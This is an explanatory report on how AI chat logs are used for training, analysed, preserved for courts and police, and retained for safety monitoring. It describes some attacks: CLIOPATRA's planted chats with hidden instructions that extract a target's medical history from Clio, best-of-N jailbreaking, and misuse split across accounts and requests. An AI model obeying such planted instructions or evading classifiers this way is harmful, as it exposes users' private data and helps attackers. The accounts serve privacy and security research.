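The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the programming tool Claude Code from those accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) excluded services sold under commercial terms, such as Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API. A teacher's questions could therefore be used for training if she asked them from her personal account, but not if she asked them from her school's Claude account.

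New users chose at sign-up whether Anthropic could train on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up window asking them to choose by 28 September 2025, a deadline that Anthropic later moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After the deadline, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed.

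The pop-up had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small switch for training, which was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) called this a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It also noted that OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start without much publicity. Anthropic did at least show its users a notice, which they eventually had to answer.

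### The terms in force now

In October 2025 Anthropic stated in a help article that it would keep the chats of users who declined training in its back-end storage for up to 30 days. By July 2026 the article no longer included that passage. The 30 days now start only when a user deletes a chat, so Anthropic no longer publishes a limit for users who decline training and never delete their chats. Its practice may not have changed, since Claude's chat history lets users reopen old conversations until they delete them.

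According to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?*, the longer retention periods for flagged chats (two years) and safety scores (seven years) already applied in July 2024. At that time, Anthropic kept users' feedback for ten years, which the new terms cut to five.

A user who turns training off may still contribute some data. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists two exceptions. If the safety systems flag a chat, Anthropic may use it to train the models that detect misuse. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive stay out of training unless the user copies their contents into the chat. Incognito chats stay out even when the training setting is on.

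Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026, mainly to cover connected apps and identity checks, which can include biometric verification (PPC Land, *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, 2026). Users' choice about whether their chats are used for training did not change.

### One chat from 2025 to 2030

Suppose a nurse with a personal account asks Claude for advice about a complaint against him. The table shows how the published terms would apply to his chat on a series of hypothetical dates.

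| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | He starts the chat | Anthropic cannot train on it, because he has not opted in |
| 5 September 2025 | He presses "Accept" and leaves the switch on | None yet, because he has not resumed the chat |
| 12 September 2025 | He resumes it and gives one answer a thumbs-down | Anthropic may train on the conversation and keep a feedback copy until September 2030 |
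| 1 February 2026 | Anthropic starts a training run that includes the chat | The chat begins to influence the weights |
| 15 March 2026 | He turns training off and deletes the chat | It leaves his history at once and back-end storage by 14 April; future runs must exclude it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases the model | The model keeps whatever it learned from the chat |

Resuming the chat in September probably made the June part available for training too, because Anthropic's training data includes "the entire related conversation". He might reasonably have thought the old terms still covered what he wrote under them.

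Deletion would have worked best before 12 September, while the chat was only a service record. Between then and February, Anthropic could still have removed the chat from the training corpus, though the company does not say whether it would also have erased the de-identified copy. Once the training run had started, deletion could only have kept his chat out of the training of later models.

The feedback copy is easy to forget, and he may have trouble getting it erased because Anthropic unlinks it from his account before using it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* warns that deletion rights over training data are limited and that deletion requests are complex to handle.

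### What six developers' policies allow

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University compared the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents in force in May 2025, starting from each company's main privacy policy and following its links to other policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find terms that the main policy did not mention. They labelled each passage by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second researcher checked the labels. They added Anthropic's 2025 change of terms before publication.

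All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. The study's text and its summary table are inconsistent on whether Google offered a clear way to opt out, which suggests that an ordinary user could learn little from the same pages.

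The table below gives the terms of four companies as of May 2025 and Anthropic's as of summer 2026. The study did not cover xAI.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Retention | Human review | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Up to 5 years for training copies | Authorised staff, for flagged chats | No accounts under 18 |
| OpenAI | Yes, with an opt-out | Some chats indefinitely; temporary chats 30 days | Yes, for training | Accounts from 13; probably trains on their chats |
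| Google | Yes | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36; 3 years after human review | Yes, for training | Trains on chats of those aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes, with no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | Policy unclear; contractors told reporters they read chats | Accounts from 13; probably trains on their chats |
| Microsoft | Yes, with an opt-out | Deletes chats periodically | Not specified | Accounts from 13; does not train on signed-in users under 18 |

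King and colleagues inferred the entries for minors at OpenAI and Meta. Neither company described separate treatment for teenagers, so they concluded that both probably trained on teenagers' chats as they did on adults'. The study was also limited to what companies disclosed. Only Microsoft said that it removes names, addresses and similar details from chats before training, but others may do so without mentioning it.

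Some of the terms have changed since the study appeared. Anthropic did not check users' ages then, but its 2026 policy allows it to ask for proof of age. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements in most countries. Meta's change is a clear example of what King and colleagues had warned about, that companies were blurring the boundaries between chatbots and their other products.

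### Studying logs without reading them

Developers also want to know what people use their chatbots for, and they can find out without training on the chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A small model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a larger model writes a title and short description for each cluster. Another model checks the descriptions and discards any that could identify someone. Analysts see only the descriptions that remain, such as one for people asking Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game. This costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

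Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A conversation minimum alone would not be enough, because one person might have 200 chats about her divorce. Anthropic has not published the minimums. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a cluster of 30 about a rare disease would never appear. Dropping small clusters protects those patients but also hides uncommon kinds of misuse.

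Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw chats contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. A model did the scoring, and it was right on 98% of a separate set of test cases. The experiment is good evidence against accidental leaks in ordinary use, but it did not test deliberate attempts to cause a leak.

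Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested such an attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and added similar chats so that they would land in the same cluster as the target's. These chats contained hidden instructions to reveal what the target had written. The minimum cluster size gave no protection because the attacker's own chats filled the cluster. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories it reported were almost always correct. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed a larger number at once.

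Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but accepted the general risk. In August 2026 it opened the system to outside researchers in a pilot, and reported that testers it had brought in could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests did not cover an attacker who plants conversations, and that publishing the results gives people a reason to try. Some other systems offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but Tamkin and colleagues consider such a guarantee difficult to provide for free-text descriptions as detailed as Clio's.

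These protections do not apply when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. Safety staff need to find the people responsible, so those runs skip the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. In one case, staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic banned the accounts because they were working together.

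### Arguments over the default

Anthropic argued that training on real chats would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. Turning sharing on by default has an advantage because people who opt in are unlikely to be typical, and a model trained only on their chats may serve everyone else less well. Microsoft makes a similar point about regional languages and interests. Users also benefit from other people's chats whether or not they share their own, so many who would agree to share never get round to opting in. However, Anthropic did not estimate the size of the improvement in its announcement, which makes it hard to weigh against five years of storage.

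The safety argument for the change is weaker than it looks. In 2024, when Anthropic still trained on consumer chats only with permission, Clio already showed that the company's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic can use flagged chats to correct such errors without users' consent. It needs permission mainly to use harmful chats that the classifiers miss, such as the translations of sexually explicit text that Clio also found.

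Most people never change a default, and King and colleagues doubt that users understand what they are agreeing to. People tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine, and often describe relatives or patients who have no say in how the chats are used. Storing chats for five years also means a breach could expose more of them. By contrast, companies generally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customers opt in, and some customers negotiate zero data retention.

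Suppose 30 out of 100 users would agree to training if neither answer were preselected, and 80 agree when the switch is already on. The company gains the chats of 50 more people, and their agreement is the most doubtful. Anthropic was already making users choose before they could continue, so it could have left the switch unset with little inconvenience to anyone who wanted to share. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in, and that developers filter personal information out of chats by default.

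### Enforcement in Europe

Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so The Decoder expected regulators to take an interest in Anthropic's pop-up. But consent is only one legal basis for using personal data. All the companies in the Stanford study that cited the GDPR claimed another, legitimate interest, which does not require users to opt in. A company that relies on it must still let users object, and a setting to turn training off helps it do so.

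Article 9 protects health data more strictly, so legitimate interest is not enough. To train on a chat about depression, a company would need explicit consent or another exception, and a user who overlooks a preselected switch has not given explicit consent. The member states' proposed amendments would loosen this rule for AI development.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to test the rules. It opened an inquiry after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). In that decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis,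 and had not properly informed users. It also accused the company of not reporting the March breach and not checking users' ages. The finding on legal basis did not mean that training on chats always requires consent.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision to fine OpenAI on 18 March 2026, a year after suspending it. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one member state deals chiefly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users in February 2024, after the conduct in question but before the fine. The court annulled the decision because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority by the time of the fine, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the judge never examined whether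 OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

The rule saves companies from conflicting orders in 27 countries. But if a company can change its lead regulator after an investigation has begun, the original regulator's work may be wasted. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian fine as the only final GDPR action of its kind in Europe, so its annulment left none in force.

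Ireland's regulator is still examining OpenAI. It acted quickly in August 2024, when it took the social network X to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train xAI's Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. In May 2025, however, an appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, and accepted in a preliminary ruling that legitimate interest could justify the training. Training on private chats is harder for developers to justify, because users never published them.

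## Chats kept for a court: The New York Times v. OpenAI

OpenAI promises to delete a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. For four and a half months in 2025, an American court barred it from doing so. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT's models, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had passed those articles on to users. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts 20 million chats, and then another 88 million.

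### The preservation order

In May 2024 the Times and other publishers asked for logs that involved their articles. They later complained that OpenAI had been deleting a significant part of its consumer logs since the lawsuit began. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who rules on disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had still not said whether it would do so without a court order.

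In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang told OpenAI to keep and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whatever the reason. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it already held tens of billions of chats, so the few it deleted could add little. Wang refused three days later because the deleted chats might differ from the rest. She imagined a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and then deleted the evidence.

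She worried that users' deletions would skew any sample of the chats. Suppose that 60 in every million chats copy an article, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. About 900,000 chats survive, of which 30 copy an article, or 33 per million. A sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying by almost half. Nobody had shown that users behave this way, and OpenAI called the idea speculation. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, nevertheless upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

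The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data. A small law firm on the Team plan therefore lost control over deletion that it would have kept on the Enterprise plan.

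OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, the company said it still held some chats from April to September because the plaintiffs wanted them, but no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period presumably starts in April because a chat deleted in the middle of that month was still within the 30 days before permanent deletion when Wang ruled. OpenAI stored these chats separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

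### The order to hand over 20 million chats

OpenAI compresses old chats and moves them to offline storage, where staff can search them only by a few details, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to unpack billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion chats, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose the chats from a list, and OpenAI began to unpack and de-identify them.

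In October the parties disagreed over how much of the sample the publishers would see. The publishers wanted all of it. OpenAI said it had agreed only to a sample that it could search, and proposed to produce the chats that matched. It would find them with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles. For the remaining chats, the publishers would get statistics from classifiers, which sort chats by topic or purpose without showing what anyone wrote.

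In its December 2025 objection to Wang's orders, OpenAI cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats would be relevant to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI questioned why it should expose almost 20 million other conversations to hand over so few relevant ones.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She also extended the order to a group of authors who are suing in the same proceedings. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026.

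Federal rules require that the evidence one side demands be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Wang held that chats that reproduce an article are relevant to the publishers' claim, and that all other chats are relevant to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes, so the publishers had a reason to examine the unrelated chats too. On proportionality, she found the burden small because OpenAI was already de-identifying all 20 million chats.

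She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere, but thought three measures protected users adequately: reducing the sample from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, de-identifying the chats, and limiting how the parties may use them through a protective order. She also pointed to a copyright suit by music publishers in which Anthropic had to produce five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily. OpenAI's sample also contained whole conversations, whereas Anthropic's contained single prompts and answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

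OpenAI's strongest precedent was a 2010 ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped a regulator from obtaining thousands of wiretapped calls until a judge had limited them to relevant ones. Stein distinguished it because the callers had not known they were being recorded, while ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). This is true but does not settle much, since many users were also relying on the company's promises about deletion and privacy.

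### Why the search proposal failed

Stein found no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had quoted a federal rule under which courts must limit discovery if a party can get the evidence with less burden from "some other source", but a filtered version of the same sample is hardly another source. Stein could also overturn a magistrate judge's ruling on evidence only if it was clearly wrong, whether or not he would have ordered the same thing himself.

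The proposal also had a practical weakness. National Law Review notes that when one side controls the search tools and matching rules, the other cannot check that the results are complete or test a different theory. N-gram matching finds copied sentences but misses a close paraphrase. The publishers also wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented stories and attributed them to the Times, which n-gram matching would miss because those stories match no real article.

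The court could have met both concerns by having OpenAI host the sample on a closed system, let the publishers' experts run their own software there, and release only matching chats and totals. The experts would have needed to read some chats to check their software, but far fewer than 20 million. The public record of the dispute does not show that either side proposed this. The publishers wanted the sample on a hard drive or in a dedicated private cloud, while OpenAI wanted the two sides to agree on the searches.

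### De-identifying the chats

OpenAI's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. It also removes passwords, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT's Demand for 20 Million ChatGPT Conversations*. In two sworn statements, OpenAI's witnesses said they had not designed it to remove private details that don't identify anyone directly, such as medical histories, source code or trading strategies. If a pharmacist in a small town asks ChatGPT about divorcing the mayor, anyone who knows the town could still identify them both from the chat after their names are deleted.

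In its objection, OpenAI cites a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. Language models have since made this much easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as where each person lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and running the text through an anonymisation tool first did not prevent these inferences. In 2026 Tianshi Li used AI agents with web search on 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names, and linked six of them to specific scientific works.

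The lawyers and experts in this case have little reason to do the same, and a judge could punish them if they did. The Times says that the handover puts no user's privacy at risk. Several sets of plaintiffs now hold the sample, so the more likely danger is that someone hacks or leaks one of the copies. OpenAI points out that a protective order does not undo the first disclosure. The users whose chats are in the sample could not object, and a commentary on the ruling, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, complains that nobody asked or notified them.

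Removing too much to protect users also causes problems. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). If a tool deletes every name from a copied news story, for example, including the reporter's byline and the names of people in the story, the article becomes harder to recognise.

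### The 88 million logs and the fight over sanctions

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, but the parties first had to agree on how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). These logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reciting books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They should therefore contain more copying than later chats. The table compares the three sets of chats.

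| Set | Contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats kept under the 2025 order | Chats from April to September 2025 that OpenAI would have deleted | A small team at OpenAI, as of October 2025 |
| Sample of 20 million | Consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, without deleted or temporary ones | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts |
| Further 88 million | Chats from before the filter | The plaintiffs' side, after de-identification |

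Going by the dates and exclusions that the law firm Anderson Kill gives, the sample of 20 million chats included none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep against users' wishes. Wang had ordered OpenAI to preserve those chats in case they differed from the ones users kept. Preserving them until the parties could check may have been reasonable, but the order affected everyone who deleted a chat on a covered account that summer, and the main evidence in the case did not depend on it.

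In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of withholding logs and datasets. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that a lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". The publishers say an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted what the company had told them about its ability to search its data. If they are right, OpenAI misdescribed its search tools while asking them to trust its searches. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that in August OpenAI denied this and denied breaching the preservation order. The proposed sanctions could bar the company from relying on the sample of 20 million chats in its defence.

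The court dismissed some of the Times' claims in August, and in September the US government agreed with OpenAI that training on protected works is lawful. As of 2 November 2026, the publishers, who claim rights to 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

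### Whether any deletion period is safe

OpenAI's published deletion period was a default that a court could suspend. Users who deleted chats in June 2025 had followed the company's instructions, but OpenAI kept the text because of the court's order. The programmer Simon Willison thought this put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because paying customers might move to providers the order did not cover. Those providers could lose that advantage if they were sued and received a similar order.

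Deletion periods still limit what a court can order a company to keep. Most chats that users deleted before April 2025 were already gone when Wang ruled, so her order could not preserve them. The sample of 20 million chats exists because OpenAI keeps consumer chats until someone deletes them. Had it deleted them automatically after 30 days, hardly any from 2022 to 2024 would have survived. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if companies really cared about privacy, they would not collect all this data to begin with.

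Data that a company has never stored is safer still, but a court can order the company to start storing it. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, to save data about its visitors that its servers had held only in temporary memory. TorrentSpy responded by blocking searches from the United States. Zero data retention therefore protects a customer's past chats completely, but a court could still order the company to keep future ones.

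The publishers' case gives a good reason for developers to keep some logs. The publishers can prompt ChatGPT themselves, and did so before they sued, but OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated its prompts to get articles back. Such tests show what a model can do, but the publishers need logs to show what ordinary users received. That difference could matter a great deal in American courts, since Judge Alsup said in *Bartz* that it would have been a different case if infringing text had reached users. The publishers also cannot recreate ChatGPT as it was before the filter. If OpenAI had kept no logs from that time, it might have destroyed the only direct evidence of how often ChatGPT copied their articles.

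A developer could keep some of this evidence without keeping the chats. Whenever its filter detected a protected passage, the developer could record the passage, the date and the model version, without account details or the rest of the conversation. Publishers could then count the copies the filter caught, though they would have to trust the filter, which misses some. A developer also has little reason to record its own infringements unless a law requires it.

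### Whether chats can be privileged

Privilege keeps some communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. American courts have applied it to AI chats differently, depending mainly on who wrote the prompts and why. In *US v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Rakoff refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as privileged. The defendant, who faced fraud charges, had used a consumer version of Claude to prepare material for his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to the authorities. Work product, the separate protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit, did not apply either, because the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had.

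That month a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to work on her case. The judge treated the program as a tool, not a person, so the plaintiff had not disclosed her thoughts to her opponent by typing them into it. The two rulings are partly compatible, since a person without a lawyer has to prepare her own case. They differ more on whether a user gives up confidentiality by typing into a company's service. In 2024 a California court had already protected prompts that lawyers wrote while preparing a copyright suit against OpenAI.

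The Times has also protected some of its own chats. OpenAI wanted the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool that runs on OpenAI's models, to show that the models help journalism. The Times claimed the privilege that protects reporters' confidential work, and Wang refused OpenAI's request. OpenAI calls this a double standard, because its users also investigate stories and discuss secrets in ChatGPT. The complaint has some force, because the Times had lawyers in court to claim its privilege, while a freelance reporter whose chat was in the sample did not know there was anything to claim.

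Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect chats the way the law protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. It would help people who confide in a chatbot because they cannot afford either. But it could hide evidence against the company that runs the chatbot, for example if the parents of a dead teenager wanted to show what the chatbot had told him. A privilege that belonged to the user or his heirs, and that the company could not invoke, would avoid most of this problem.

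### Police requests and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police can demand logs without suing anyone. OpenAI's policy is to require a search warrant before it gives American police the content of chats. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known warrant asking the company to identify a user from his prompts. A suspect had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators used the text of those prompts to ask OpenAI whose account they came from.

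American police can also stop a deletion without a judge's order. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can require an online service to keep existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again, while they apply for a warrant. Courts have not settled how far the act covers chatbots.

A developer may also go to the police on its own initiative. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat, its threshold for a report. It contacted the Canadian police after the shooting. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI promised to report more cases and set up a direct contact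 with the police.

Canadian and American privacy law generally lets a company disclose data in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. People who want a duty to report compare chatbots with therapists, who in many American states must act if a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the text. Many people write violent fiction or vent anger without intending to act on it.

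Reports to the police are also unreliable because attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its review catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would send the police about 1,009 names, and fewer than 1% of them would belong to real attackers. Lowering the threshold would catch more attackers but add many more false reports. Each false report could bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear that may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

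A company can reduce the harm from errors by matching its response to the evidence. For a vague threat, it could show the user a crisis line and have a trained reviewer look at later chats. It could call the police only when there is a named target, a weapon or a date, and drop the requirement that the attack be imminent, which is hard to judge from text. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting, so a test of imminence was likely to fail in this case.

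## Chats kept for safety monitoring: the 30-day rule for the strongest models

OpenAI's staff could discuss the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages because the company had a record of them. Many business customers have agreements that bar their AI provider from keeping such records. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models and began storing every prompt and answer for at least 30 days, because it thought it would otherwise miss attacks spread over many requests. Banks, law firms and other customers objected. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that search for such attacks while the customer holds the text.

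### What zero data retention promised

By default, Anthropic promises all its business customers that it will not train on their data, but only those with a zero data retention agreement also get a promise that it will not store the data. If a law firm with such an agreement asks Claude to check a client's merger contract, no copy stays on Anthropic's servers for a hacker to steal or an opposing lawyer to demand.

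The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, using classifiers that check the prompt and the answer and can block either. The classifiers cannot compare today's request with last week's requests, because the provider no longer has them.

Zero retention always had exceptions. According to gmanch94's May 2026 guide for companies that use Claude, Anthropic could still store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic might therefore know that a request had looked dangerous without having the request. Some features, such as file uploads and batch processing, cannot work without stored data.

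Images of child abuse are another exception. American law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention, so that staff can review and report them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this in a footnote. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic made 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026 after hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued.

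### The rule for Covered Models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, so Anthropic offers it to the public. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its label for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and therefore more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

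Anthropic stores prompts to these models and the models' answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. It says it will not train on this data. The rule is tied to the model, so it also covered customers who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Most users noticed no difference. Anthropic already stored chats from personal accounts and kept those of ordinary API customers for 30 days. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which could still use Claude's other models on their old terms.

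To use a Covered Model, such an organisation has to turn on storage for a workspace, a separate area of its account. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an administrator does this by selecting 30-day retention and accepting terms that supplement the organisation's contract. Without this, a request to Fable 5.1 returns an error. The change applies only to later requests, and other workspaces keep zero retention. The administrator can reverse the change, except in a workspace that uses the customer's own encryption keys.

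Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored chats by default. If an automated system flags a chat, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

### The argument for storing chats

Anthropic's case begins with the claim that an attacker can split a serious crime into many small requests. There is good evidence for this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company described an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

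The next claim is that some of these crimes are visible only when someone puts the requests together. In the table's invented example, a man planning to break into a water company's computers uses three accounts.

| Day | Account | Request | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | List the software named in the water company's job adverts | A job applicant |
| 9 | B | Explain a published flaw in one of those programs | A student |
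| 20 | A | Write a script that finds computers without the latest updates | An IT administrator |
| 38 | C | Draft a message asking staff to sign in to a new website | An office manager |
| 52 | B | Explain what a certain security program records | A security analyst |

A classifier that saw only one of these requests would have no good reason to block it, but an analyst who saw all five and knew that the accounts shared a payment card would have good reason to investigate. Even then, the man might be a consultant the water company hired to test its defences.

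Stolen customer logins are a more common version of the same problem. A thief who uses a bank's API key may send ordinary programming requests that look suspicious only when compared with the bank's usual traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that attackers have used stolen accounts and keys against the customers they belonged to, and that the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the best evidence for the second claim, although the company has not said how many of the attacks it would have caught anyway.

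The last claim is that linking requests requires stored data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from one moment to the next.

Detecting an attack spread over many requests may not require keeping their full text for 30 days. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic cites, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, 300 of them would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). The attacker could send them all in an afternoon, so the provider would need only a day of records to detect the attack, and a count of near-identical requests from each account might be enough.

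Counts work badly for the water company because nobody would know in advance to count job adverts and update scripts. The full text helps, but 30 days of it are not enough, because the provider never has more than three of the five requests at once. On day 20 it holds the first three, and on day 38 it holds the second, third and fourth. When the last request arrives on day 52, only the fourth of the earlier ones remains.

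A 60-day window would cover the whole plan, but the man could then spread it over four months. The window limits how fast an attacker can work without risking detection. Slowing him down helps because the water company may repair the flaw in the meantime. A longer window also exposes more of everyone else's data. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a day has 300,000 in storage at any time under a 30-day rule and 600,000 under a 60-day rule. Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argued only for storage over "a meaningful period of time".

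In a review of 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 biology research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm or were doing legitimate science, but some had hidden the purpose of their work to avoid its safeguards.

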